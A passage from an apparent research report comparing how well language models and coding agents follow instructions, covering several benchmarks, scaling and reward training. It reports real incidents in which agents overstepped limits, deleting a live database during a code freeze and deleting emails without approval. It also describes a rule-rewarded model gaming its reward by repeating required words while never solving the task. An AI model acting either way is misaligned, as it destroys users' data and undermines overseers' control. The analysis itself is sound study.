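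Models most often broke rules about the number of tool calls and the content of the final answer. Ye and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for eventually finishing a task by trial and error, which teaches them to ignore a limit on attempts. In final answers, models tended to summarize the tools' output and leave out items the prompt required.

Claude Opus 4.6 broke more rules than GPT-5.2 but corrected 65% of its errors after feedback, the highest rate of any model. OpenAI o3 corrected only 19%. Some violations can't be corrected, because exceeding the limit on rounds ends the task.

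Which of the two scores matters depends on the software around the model. In CCTU, the program stops a forbidden call before it has any effect, so a corrected breach adds only a few steps. Without such a program, the agent may already have sent an email or changed a record by the time anyone objects. The strict score, where Claude Opus 4.6 loses its lead, therefore matters more for a company that can't block forbidden actions.

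### Most checks pass, most tasks fail

OctoBench mostly measures whether coding agents follow the rules from all seven sources, rather than whether their programs work. About 79% of its 7,098 checks concern formats, styles and policies, and only 2% concern testing. Ding and colleagues had an agent based on GPT-5.1 attempt every task 16 times, and GPT-5.1 turned recordings of these attempts into a checklist. Three judge models then scored the eight tested models, and the researchers averaged the judges' scores. The table shows six of the tested models, and its last three columns break down the all-rules score by coding tool.

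| Model | Per-rule score | All-rules score | Claude Code | Kilo | Droid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 28.1% | 28.4% | 20.0% | 40.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 83.9% | 18.2% | 18.6% | 16.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 14.7% | 14.8% | 15.2% | 12.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1% | 14.7% | 16.7% | 4.4% | 7.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 80.1% | 13.0% | 14.4% | 5.0% | 8.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 79.8% | 9.7% | 10.8% | 3.7% | 5.2% |

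A long checklist by itself produces a gap like the one between the two overall scores, though Ding and colleagues interpret that gap as a sign that models are fragile in long tasks. If the failures had been independent of one another, the gap would have been wider, and Claude Opus 4.5's all-rules score would have been 0.6% instead of 28.1%. In tasks where it failed at least one check, it failed about 20% of the checks, or six to seven out of 33. Fixing a single weakness would therefore turn few of these tasks into full passes.

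The all-rules score is also very sensitive to errors in the checklist and in judging. A human audit found that more than 95% of the checks were clear, grounded in the evidence and free of conflicts or duplicates. If the share of flawed checks is close to 5%, the average task contains one or two. A judge that wrongly fails 1% of checks would fail more than a quarter of flawless 33-check tasks, while the per-rule score would drop by only one point. For Claude Opus 4.5, the all-rules score ranged from 25.9% to 31.3% depending on the judge. Some of the researchers also work for MiniMax, whose M2.1 model came second, though all three judges ranked it second.

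Rules from skill files were harder to follow than rules from memory files. Claude Opus 4.5 passed every skill check in 58% of cases and MiniMax-M2.1 in 12%. Skill files often describe multi-step procedures, and some coding tools load them only when needed, so an agent can fail by never opening the file. However, flawed checks were most common for skill files and tool definitions, which may explain some of the difference.

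### Do coding tools make a difference?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed every rule in 16.7% of its tasks in Claude Code but only 4.4% in Kilo. Ding and colleagues conclude that many models' instruction following doesn't transfer well between coding tools.

The three tools appear to have run different numbers of tasks. If every task had run in all three, the overall score would equal the average of the three tool scores. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that average is 9.6%, but its overall score is 14.7%. The published figures are consistent with about 80% of the tasks running in Claude Code and only about 13 tasks running in Droid. If so, a single task would move a Droid score by almost eight points, and the 12 points by which Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher in Droid than in Claude Code would amount to one or two tasks.

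The per-rule scores also suggest that the choice of tool has no large effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which passed 80.9% of checks in both Claude Code and Kilo. Its failures in Kilo were spread over more tasks, but that could be due to either the tool or the tasks. A fair comparison would run identical tasks with identical rules in every tool. Developers who switch tools still have a reason to retest their rules, because each tool adds its own reminders and loads project files differently.

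Most models had lower all-rules scores in longer sessions, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the exception. Harder jobs take more turns, so this pattern doesn't show that the number of turns caused the failures.

### When the sources contradict each other

Ding and colleagues kept the main tasks free of contradictions and wrote 32 more tasks with exactly one contradiction each. When the system prompt conflicted with a project's rule file, every model favored the system prompt, in 61% to 94% of cases. When the user conflicted with the rule file, every model favored the user, in 67% to 96% of cases. The models differed when the user conflicted with the system prompt. Gemini 3 Pro followed the system prompt 60% of the time and Doubao-Seed-1.8 36% of the time.

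Whether models obeyed a rule depended on what it said as well as who wrote it. In one group of tasks, the system prompt banned emoji and the user asked for many. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always obeyed the ban, Claude Opus 4.5 obeyed it half the time, and MiniMax-M2.1 never did. In another group, the system prompt absolutely forbade a command that discards saved work, and the user asked for that command to undo three changes. Six of the eight models never ran it, including MiniMax-M2.1. Doubao-Seed-1.8 refused in a quarter of cases and ChatGLM-4.6 in none, although ChatGLM-4.6 first took steps that looked like precautions. Most models treated the ban on a destructive command as more binding than rules about style. Each group had few tasks, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

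When Ding and colleagues reran the task and told the agent in the request which checks it had failed, ChatGLM-4.6's all-rules score rose from 21% to 38% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 38% to 46%. Both scores were still below 50%, and some of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

### Four ways to arrange a rule file

Developers often advise each other to keep rule files short and put important rules at the top. Damon McMillan tested four such choices separately in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*. He used one trivial rule, that agents must begin every new or changed function (a named block of code) with the comment "// @tracked", and a program searched the finished code for the comment. Without the rule, agents never wrote it in 1,669 functions, so its presence shows that they had followed the file.

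The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. The table shows the share of functions that carried the comment.

| What varied | Settings | Share of functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60%, 65%, 68%, 64% |
| Position of the rule in 250 lines | Line 2, 63, 128, 187, 250 | 68%, 63%, 64%, 64%, 62% |
| Number of files | One; two; two plus files in subfolders | 68%, 68%, 62% |
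| Contradicting rule in a second file | Absent, present | 64%, 64% |

None of the four had a statistically detectable effect. The data favor "no effect" over the alternative by about ten to one for length and nineteen to one for contradiction, which is evidence that these two have little or no effect. This applies only up to 500 lines.

The evidence on rule position and number of files is weaker. The largest observed differences were about six percentage points, with a margin of error of about the same size, so a true drop of ten points is still possible. This conflicts with McMillan's argument that the experiment rules out effects above about six points. Putting an important rule at the top takes no extra effort and may help slightly.

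Surprisingly, the contradiction had no effect. The second file banned ordinary comments inside functions, which directly conflicts with the target rule. But the target rule was more specific, and the file justified the comment as a requirement of an internal code audit. A sensible programmer might well treat it as an exception to a general ban. Two equally specific rules could produce a different result.

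### What did affect the rule

Compliance depended much more on the task than on the file. The comment appeared in 84% of functions when the agent built a button and in 71% when it built an analytics page, but in only 45% when it rewrote an existing sidebar. The sidebar was the only task that consisted mainly of changing existing code, so the experiment can't show whether editing is generally harder than writing from scratch.

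Compliance also fell as the agent wrote more functions. Each additional function lowered the odds of a comment by 5.6% on average. At this rate, an agent that starts at 75% compliance would fall to about 56% after 15 more functions. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis and had not planned to test it, so a separate experiment needs to confirm it.

The decline was also uneven. In the analytics task, the share of functions with the comment fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% after the fifteenth in files for interface components, but stayed high in files that define whole pages and layouts. In a task that added a login system, the share didn't decline overall. A growing context can't explain these differences by itself, because all the files in a session share the same context. In half of the sessions with an omission, the first one came by the fourth function, which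 is too early for gradual forgetting to be a good explanation.

On the larger tasks, agents rarely followed the rule for a whole session, which the per-function averages don't show. Of the 1,150 sessions with a rule file, 756 had at least one omission. At most 82 of these were on the two smallest tasks, which usually required a single function. So at least 674 of the 690 sessions on the three larger tasks, or about 98%, had an omission.

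The agent explicitly mentioned the rule in about a tenth of sessions, and even in those, 28% of functions lacked the comment. After controlling for the task, there was no detectable connection between following the rule and how well a session's code passed the project's tests. Running those tests would therefore not reveal the missing comments, but a separate program could find them by searching for the comment in each function.

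A stronger model did not necessarily do better. With the same file, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the comment in 55% of functions and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 68%. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 82%, but it ran in a newer version of Claude Code with extended reasoning switched on, so the improvement may come from the model, the software or the reasoning. Opus 4.7 also asked a question instead of writing code in a quarter of all trials.

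### Incidents in real use

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his project's live database during a code freeze. He had told the agent not to change anything without his permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that the open-source agent OpenClaw had started deleting emails from her inbox. She had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. Yue believed it did this because compaction had removed her instruction from its context. The experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that this can happen, but the explanation for this incident is Yue's own.

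Both reports show that agents break explicit standing rules outside the laboratory, where the damage is real. They can't show how often this happens, because nobody counts the sessions in which an agent respects a code freeze, and few people would report a missing comment. Tests provide failure rates, but on tasks that researchers chose for their difficulty. For OctoBench's system prompts, Ding and colleagues collected rules that agents were known to break, so its failure rates are probably higher than those in everyday programming.

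An incident report also rarely establishes the cause. Replit's agent may no longer have had the instruction in its context, may have misjudged what its command would do, or may have prioritized finishing the job over the freeze. Researchers can test such explanations by restoring the rule and rerunning the session, as Chen did with the edited summaries. After a real deletion, investigators usually have only a log and the agent's own explanation, which the model generates afterward and which may be wrong. Whatever the cause, the damage was possible because both agents had permission to delete the data and the written rule was the only safeguard.

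## Larger and newer models on the same tests

Running the same test on successive models shows whether failures are becoming rarer, but not why, since a new release usually changes more than size. Testing whether larger models do better requires comparing models of different sizes from the same family and generation.

### From 500 keywords to 5,000

The largest gain between generations is on IFScale, a benchmark that *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* introduced in July 2025. The researchers asked 20 models to write a business report while following between 10 and 500 instructions, each to include one exact word. They took the words from American companies' annual filings and kept the 500 that were hardest for a small model to predict. Each model wrote five reports at each of 50 instruction counts, and a program searched the reports for the words. The researchers reran the prompt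 if a model refused, returned a bare list or wrote incoherent text.

The best per-rule score with 500 keywords was 68%, so about 160 of the words were missing. Scores declined in three ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stayed nearly perfect up to 150 keywords or more and then fell. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily from the start. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout dropped steeply even with few keywords, and models of this kind leveled off at 7% to 15%.

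o3's reports also became noticeably less coherent when it had to include 500 keywords. They were only about 1,500 tokens long, so roughly every third word had to be a keyword. The average time o3 took to write a report rose from 26 seconds with 10 keywords to 220 seconds with 250.

Arize repeated the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It first reran three of the original models and got similar curves, within 3 percentage points at low loads and about 10 points at 500 keywords. Current models given the original prompt and words reached 100% at 500 keywords, so Arize had to enlarge the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find their limits.

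| Model | Result in the enlarged test |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% of keywords included, up to 5,000, apart from a dip at 4,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Very high scores up to 5,000; beyond that, it often used up its output on reasoning and wrote little or no report |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About half of the keywords included at 5,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Omissions from about 750 keywords; nearly half missing at 2,000 |

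Arize sells software for monitoring and evaluating AI agents, and it published these results in a blog post without peer review. It made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5, including some trial runs, whereas the full original test takes 250 calls per model. Claude Opus 4.7 often refused to answer, apparently because a safety filter reacted to combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". Arize removed the suspicious words and retried, so Claude's score covers only the reports it wrote. The claimed tenfold improvement also depends on the model. Arize puts the old limit at 200 to 300 keywords, and DeepSeek's 750 is about three times that.

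The comparison at 500 keywords is the most reliable part, because old and new models were given the same prompts. Memorization probably doesn't explain the gain. Kutomanov points out that IFScale draws a random set of words for every prompt, so a model could not have learned the answers in advance.

Eliav's essays are a partial independent check on Arize's results, since most of the essay rules also required or banned a single word. Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, never followed all the rules in an 80-rule prompt. Eliav's essays had to be short and within a fixed word range, while a model can make an IFScale report as long as it needs. The essay result therefore doesn't contradict Arize's high figures, but it does show that they depend on the model being free to write at length.

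The figure for GPT-5.5 also needs care, because 99% is a per-rule score. At 5,000 keywords it leaves an average of 50 words missing from each report. If the omissions were independent, the chance of a complete report would be

$$0.99^{5000}\approx 10^{-22}$$

To have an even chance of including every keyword in a report, the model could omit only about one word in 7,200, or an average of 0.7 words per report. Omissions may cluster in a few bad reports, which would leave more of the others complete, but Arize doesn't give the share of complete reports. The model would work very well for a company that needs most of its keywords in the text, but a company that needs every keyword would still have to check each report and add what is missing.

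### Why the same model has a half-success point of seven

In Vasileva's test, GPT-5.5 follows every rule in less than half of its responses once there are seven rules. This contrasts with its result on 5,000 keywords partly because Vasileva's figure counts only flawless responses, while Arize's counts individual words. But the scoring can't explain most of the difference. GPT-5.5's per-rule score with seven mixed rules was 83.8%, so it broke about 16% of the rules, compared with missing 1% of the 5,000 keywords.

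The rest comes from the rules themselves. Required words are among the easiest of Vasileva's rules to follow, and adding one keyword seldom makes another harder to include if the text can get longer. Vasileva's prompts also contain rules about counts, order and length, which interfere with one another far more.

The half-success point would be far higher for keywords alone. If the reported 100% at 500 keywords isn't rounded, every report at that level was complete, so GPT-5.5's half-success point is above 500, though a complete report is unlikely at 5,000. The same model can therefore have a half-success point of seven for one set of rules and several hundred or more for another. Arize treats keywords as a stand-in for instructions in general and concludes that developers can now write much longer instruction files for agents. It adds that the test doesn't prove that models will follow every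 kind of instruction in those files. The results for skill files in OctoBench support that caution.

Newer models also did better on Vasileva's mixed rules. The table averages over all loads from one to twelve rules.

| Model | Per-rule score | All-rules score | Half-success point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 34.0% | 18.8% | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 35.6% | 23.2% | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 |
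| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49.4% | 17.3% | 2 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 55.6% | 31.6% | 3 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so the half-success point rose from two to seven in less than five months. Some of this gain came from fewer refusals, which made up about half of GPT-5.2's failures on satisfiable prompts and 17% of GPT-5.5's. Excluding refusals raises GPT-5.2's all-rules score to about 32% and GPT-5.5's to about 68%, so GPT-5.5 was still about twice as successful on the prompts it answered. The true difference may be larger if GPT-5.2 mostly refused the harder prompts.

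The Claude figures are less reliable as a trend, partly because Claude 4.7 Opus had a larger token limit than the other models. The sequence also switches from a Sonnet model to the more expensive and probably larger Opus line, so differences in the scores may reflect model size as well as generation.

### Progress in conversations

Newer models score far higher than early ones on Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge*, which tests models in conversations of several turns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 41.4% in early 2025. On the October 2026 leaderboard, the two leaders are GPT 6.1 Sol at 81.95%, with a margin of error of about four points, and Gemini 4 Argon at 78.70%, with a margin of about five. Their scores are too close to rank one above the other.

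The doubling is not an exact measure of progress. In February 2026, Scale Labs switched the judge model to Gemini 2.5 Pro and revised the questions for 54 tasks. Gupta and Siegel (2026) report in *MultiChallenge Update* that the new judge's agreement with human raters is over five percentage points higher. They removed cases in which several answers could reasonably count as correct. These changes should make later scores more accurate, but scores from 2025 and October 2026 are not strictly comparable.

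The choice of tasks also exaggerates the improvement. Human reviewers kept a conversation only if at least three of six models from 2024 failed it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the six. This lowers the six models' scores, so a new model that is no better overall but makes different mistakes would score higher. Scale Labs acknowledges this bias.

Comparisons that leave out the six models and use the revised leaderboard avoid most of these problems. The scores below come from the April and October 2026 copies.

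| Developer | Successive models and their scores |
|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 65.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 71.4%, Gemini 4 Argon 78.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 39.4%, GPT-5 63.2%, GPT-5.1 63.4%, GPT-5.4 Pro 69.2%, GPT 6.1 Sol 82.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 51.6%, Claude Opus 4 58.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 57.2%, Claude Opus 4.5 59.0% |

A new generation of models often brings a large gain on this test, but not always. Google's scores rose with every generation, by 25 points in total. OpenAI's scores rose in steps, the first of which included a switch to a model that reasons before answering. Anthropic's scores barely changed between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5.

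In March 2026, when three models scored between 63% and 66%, Gupta and Siegel suggested that current methods might have a soft ceiling at about 66%. By April, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 71.4% and Meta's Muse Spark 75.5%, so the plateau was not a limit of those methods.

These MultiChallenge scores average four kinds of task, so they don't measure the share of standing rules that a model keeps. Only one kind, instruction retention, tests whether a model still follows an instruction from the first turn. The others require it to connect details the user mentioned earlier, revise a text over several rounds, and stay consistent with its earlier answers without giving in to a user who is wrong. The judge sees only the final reply and answers one yes-or-no question about it, such as whether any recipe contains nuts, so a model that broke a rule mid-conversation but followed it again at the end would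 pass.

Gupta and Siegel found the most improvement in instruction retention and in memory for user details, which is encouraging for standing rules. Revising earlier texts remained much harder: models averaged about 38.5%, and the best scored 57.5%. They attribute the gains to larger models, but they compared model generations, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of other changes. They also don't report the leading models' scores for instruction retention, so it is unclear how close those models are to keeping every early instruction.

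### A test that is nearly solved

IFEval has the longest history of the program-scored tests. In November 2023, GPT-4 followed every rule in 76.9% of its responses under the strict check. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.9% for GPT-5. If both figures come from the strict check, the failure rate fell from 23% of the 541 prompts to 4%, or about 22 prompts. That leaves almost no room to distinguish the best models, and some of the remaining failures may be errors by the checker.

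A high score may also reflect familiarity with the test. Developers have had the prompts since 2023, and Vasileva cites the study that introduced IFBench as evidence that models had overfitted to the types of rule in them. Dong and colleagues tested whether models could pass slight variations of the same prompts. They had a language model write ten variations of each original prompt. Some reworded the request, while others added a requirement that the program didn't score or changed a detail, such as the length from at least 400 words to around 450. Another model then removed faulty prompts.

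A model got credit for a group only if it passed all ten prompts. On this measure, GPT-5 did best of the 46 models tested. It scored about 78%, a relative drop of 18.3% from the original test. The relative drop was 54.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 61.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model.

These declines look like proof that a change of wording confuses models, but most of GPT-5's decline, at least, doesn't require that explanation. A model that passes any single prompt 95.9% of the time, with independent failures, would pass ten in a row only

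$$0.959^{10}\approx 66\%$$

of the time. GPT-5's 78% is higher than that, so its failures tended to fall in the same groups. The score drops mainly because ten prompts give a model ten chances to fail, just as ten rules do. Comparing the ten variants with ten attempts at the original prompt would show how much the changes themselves matter.

A pilot experiment with one model, Qwen3-8B, gives better evidence of sensitivity to small changes. Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with a length limit and varied only the limit, from 50 to 800 words in steps of 10, and its wording ("at least", "at most" or "around"). Success varied sharply with the number. Many responses that met a limit of 600 words failed at 610, although 610 is slightly easier to meet. A model that behaves this way hasn't learned to control length reliably, even if its average score is good.

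The ten-prompt measure also changed the ranking. Gemma 3 27B was 17th on the original IFEval and 7th on the new measure. Models with similar scores on a standard test may therefore differ in how consistently they handle related requests, and that consistency matters more to a business that receives thousands of them.

### IFBench and the index that dropped it

Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, created IFBench because IFEval had become too easy. Its rules include matching the length of sentences, avoiding consecutive words with the same first letter, and placing a keyword in an exact position. In May 2026, Ai2 published scores measured by the benchmarking organization Artificial Analysis.

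| Model | IFBench score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 54.3% to 58.6% |

Scores on IFBench depend more on the developer than on a model's general ability. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, but Claude trailed Gemini by about 20 points on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis attributes this to what companies train for. He says coding and tool use get most of the post-training effort because gains there carry over to other tasks, while precise instruction following rarely improves as a by-product. His explanation fits the way scores cluster by developer, but the scores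 alone can't confirm it, since nobody outside the companies knows exactly how they trained these models. Ai2, which made IFBench, also has an interest in presenting the test as important.

No single test is enough to determine which models follow instructions best. Claude 4.7 Opus came second of fifteen models in Vasileva's test, which also uses artificial rules and program checks. Grok 4.1 came second to last there, although its successor, Grok 4.20, led on IFBench. The token limits, reasoning settings and versions differed, so the contrast may exaggerate how much the rules matter. Gains between versions also differ by test. The IFBench score rose by two points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, while the half-success point in Vasileva's test rose from three for GPT-5.4 Pro to seven for GPT-5.5.

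Artificial Analysis still used IFBench in May 2026, but the list of tests in version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index, from September, doesn't include it. The announcement of that version describes two other changes and doesn't mention IFBench, so the organization had probably removed it in an earlier update. Artificial Analysis says its recent changes bring the index closer to real work, use more private test questions and reduce the number of tests that models have nearly solved. The first two aims may explain the removal, because IFBench's rules are artificial and its questions are public. The third is a less convincing reason, because the top score in May was still below 83%. The May scores are the newest ones this report can rely on, and they don't cover GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 4 Argon.

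The new index includes one test, AutomationBench-AA, that heavily penalizes breaking a rule. Agents carry out 657 business workflows in simulated applications, and a single guardrail violation reduces the score for the whole task to zero. GPT-6 Astra completed every objective without a violation in 41.6% of workflows, Claude Fable 5.1 in 32.1% and Claude Opus 5 in 28.3%. Each of these flagship models from late 2026 still failed most workflows by leaving objectives incomplete, breaking a rule or both. The figures combine the two kinds of failure, so they don't give the rate of violations.

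### Comparing sizes within a family

The clearest comparison of size in Vasileva's test is between two Llama 3.1 models, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 405 billion. Meta released both in 2024, so they are outdated, but they belong to the same generation and neither reasons before answering.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Per-rule score, one rule | 56.2% | 62.4% |
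| Per-rule score, eight rules | 41.2% | 43.0% |
| Per-rule score, twelve rules | 36.3% | 37.3% |
| All-rules score, all loads | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| Half-success point | 2 | 2 |

The larger model, with almost six times as many parameters, had an all-rules score only 0.8 points higher. Each model answered about 4,000 satisfiable prompts, so a difference that small could be due to chance. The larger model had a real advantage of about six points on single rules, but this shrank as the number of rules grew. In this model family, size helped with understanding or carrying out a rule but made almost no difference to following many at once.

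Vasileva generalizes that scale does not predict how well models combine rules. The Llama results support this, but Vasileva's own example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, is weaker evidence. It did better on single rules than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the cheaper and presumably smaller model, but had a lower per-rule score overall (42.1% compared with 56.6%). However, Gemini 3.1 Pro often left out the answer tags, so its low score may have little to do with size. It also had a larger share of flawless responses than Flash-Lite (39.4% compared with 24.1%).

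In long conversations, the effect of size depends on how the rules change. Canaverde and colleagues tested three sizes each of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 in their 50-turn conversations. The table shows how many percentage points each model's accuracy fell between the first and last turns.

| Model | One rule at turn 1 | Three rules at turn 1 | Rules added every ten turns | Random additions and replacements |
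|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 12.5 | 28.5 | 71.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 15.0 | 30.5 | 65.5 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 16.0 | 33.0 | 50.0 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.5 | 62.0 | 93.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34.0 | 54.0 | 81.0 | 27.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40.0 | 54.5 | 78.5 | 30.5 |

With 200 conversations per schedule, chance can shift the gap between two models' declines by about ten points. The three Qwen3 models therefore declined about equally when the rules stayed the same, even though the largest has almost 60 times as many parameters as the smallest. When users added or replaced rules, the largest model declined much less. In the Gemma family, going from 4 to 12 billion parameters helped in almost every case, but going from 12 to 27 billion made no detectable difference.

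A model that starts with low accuracy has fewer points to lose, so a small decline doesn't imply high accuracy. Under random changes, Qwen3 235B stayed above 70% at every turn. Qwen3 4B lost 34 points, so it can't have ended above 66%, even if it started at 100%. The larger model was therefore both more stable and more accurate at the end. With a single rule, the declines were similar, but the larger model could still have been more accurate by a constant margin throughout the conversation.

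The number in a model's name can also be misleading. Qwen3 30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It uses about 3 billion, fewer than the 4 billion the smallest model uses. Comparing these two therefore tests the effect of stored parameters more than of computation per token. Qwen3 235B uses about 22 billion parameters per token and is the only one of the three that is clearly larger in both stored parameters and computation.

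OpenAI's larger open model, GPT-oss-120B, did better than GPT-oss-20B only when rules accumulated. It lost more when three rules arrived at the start (41.5 points compared with 23.5) and under random changes (41.0 compared with 32.0). This may be because the larger model writes more. With a single rule, its conversations averaged 95,000 tokens, compared with 61,000 for the smaller model, and the longest may have pushed the rule out of the context window. That can't explain the larger loss under random changes, where every active rule was recent.

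Commercial models allow a rougher comparison, because developers sell a cheaper and presumably smaller version alongside the flagship. On the April copy of MultiChallenge, Google's and Anthropic's flagships were clearly ahead of their smaller models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.4% and Flash-Lite 60.6%, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.0%, Sonnet 4.5 55.3% and Haiku 4.5 50.5%. The 8.5-point gap between Anthropic's largest and smallest 4.5 models was far bigger than the gain from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5. GPT-5 was only about four points ahead of GPT-5 mini, which is within the margin of error.

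On IFBench, the same kind of comparison shows no advantage for larger models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro were 0.1 points apart, and the leading Claude models, from Haiku to Opus, scored within 4.3 points of one another. A plausible explanation is that larger models are better at combining details from several turns, which MultiChallenge requires, whereas IFBench mostly tests whether a single response has the right form. Price is an imperfect guide to size, though. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 also followed McMillan's commenting rule more often than Claude Opus 4.6.

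Even comparing models within an open family doesn't completely isolate the effect of size. Developers can post-train each size differently, and they can train a small model on a larger one's answers, which narrows the gap between them. A difference in test scores may therefore come partly from training, which may also hide an effect of size when the scores are equal.

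## What training, extended reasoning and reminders change

Changing one thing about a single model gives clearer evidence of what causes its failures than comparing it with other models. If further training makes an 8-billion-parameter model follow rules it used to break, its size did not cause those failures. If a reminder is enough to make a model follow a rule, it was already able to do so.

The value of an improvement also depends on which failures it removes. A model passes some prompts on one attempt and fails them on the next, and almost any small improvement will turn a few of these borderline prompts into passes. Users gain much more from a change that lowers the error rate on every kind of rule, including those the model almost always broke.

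### Rewarding rules that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards turns the scoring program of a test like IFEval into a teacher. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, the paper that introduced IFBench, took ordinary requests and attached rules from two sets, the 25 types in IFEval and 29 new types. The model in training writes 16 responses to each prompt. A program checks every rule in each response and adds up the points, giving response *i* a total of $R_i$. The training algorithm, called GRPO, then compares this total with the average of the 16:

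$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the 16 totals. The algorithm makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 responses to a one-rule prompt pass, each passing response gets an $A_i$ of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. Two thousand rounds of training took about a day on eight GPUs.

If all 16 responses get the same total, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A model with a 20% chance of passing a one-rule prompt produces at least one pass in 97% of groups of 16, but a model with a 1% chance does so in only 15%. Training therefore starts with prompts the model sometimes passes, and harder ones become useful only once practice on other rules has raised its chance of passing them. Awarding points for each rule helps with longer lists, because two responses that both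 break a rule can still differ in how many they follow.

The table shows how this affected an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model that Ai2 built on Llama 3.1. AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge model to measure general answer quality.

| Test | Before | Rewarded for rules only | Rewarded for rules and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, rule types used in training | 81.1% | 92.2% | 86.1% |
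| IFBench, rule types not used in training | 25.5% | 44.6% | 30% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

Training that rewarded only rule-following removed 59% of the failures on familiar rule types and 26% of those on unfamiliar ones. Scores rose in every category of rule that Pyatkin and colleagues list, so the training did more than fix failures on borderline prompts. On IFBench, scores for rules about words rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. Scores for counting rules improved least, from 45.3% to 53.1%, which is consistent with the trouble much larger models have with counting.

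Clearly, this model had not been stuck at 25.5% because of its size. The same method raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 53.7% on IFBench, when GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50%. The best models of 2026 have since scored far higher. A larger model might also gain more from the same training, but Pyatkin and colleagues trained only small models, so their results don't show whether it would.

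The new skill also had limits. A model trained on prompts asking for at most 20 to 40 sentences did worse on a test asking for at most 1 to 20 than a model trained on the tested range. It had partly learned particular values, much as Dong and colleagues saw responses pass at 600 words and fail at 610. The transfer to IFBench was also between related skills, since the researchers wrote their new training rules to practice copying, counting and formatting, so it provides little evidence about tone or tact.

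Training on prompts with up to five or six rules gave better results on IFBench than training with fewer, even though IFBench prompts have at most two. How much training helps with unfamiliar rules depends heavily on such details of the training. In a separate comparison on identical prompts, GRPO reached only 30.6% on IFBench, and DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, reached 29.3%.

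### When the answer gets worse

The model trained only on following rules lost more than a third of its AlpacaEval score. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and required the answer to include certain words and be at least 972 words long. The trained model kept repeating the required words in bold and never solved the problem. The scoring program gives points for including the words, regardless of whether the pricing answer is correct. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points, so the model had kept most of its abilities but was using them differently.

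To counter this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second model that rates the overall quality of each answer. A response that earns points for following its rules gets one more point if its rating is above a threshold and loses half a point otherwise. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score. They describe the loss in rule-following as slight, but the model kept less than a quarter of its gain on unfamiliar rules and less than half of its gain on familiar ones. It trained for 1,100 steps, and longer training might have recovered some of the lost gains.

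Some of the original 19-point gain may therefore have come from the model neglecting the task. Many odd rules are easier to follow when the text doesn't have to be meaningful, as Llama's repeated sentences in Vasileva's test also showed. Developers who report a large gain on a program-checked test should also report answer quality on the same prompts.

### Longer lists, and rules that need a judge

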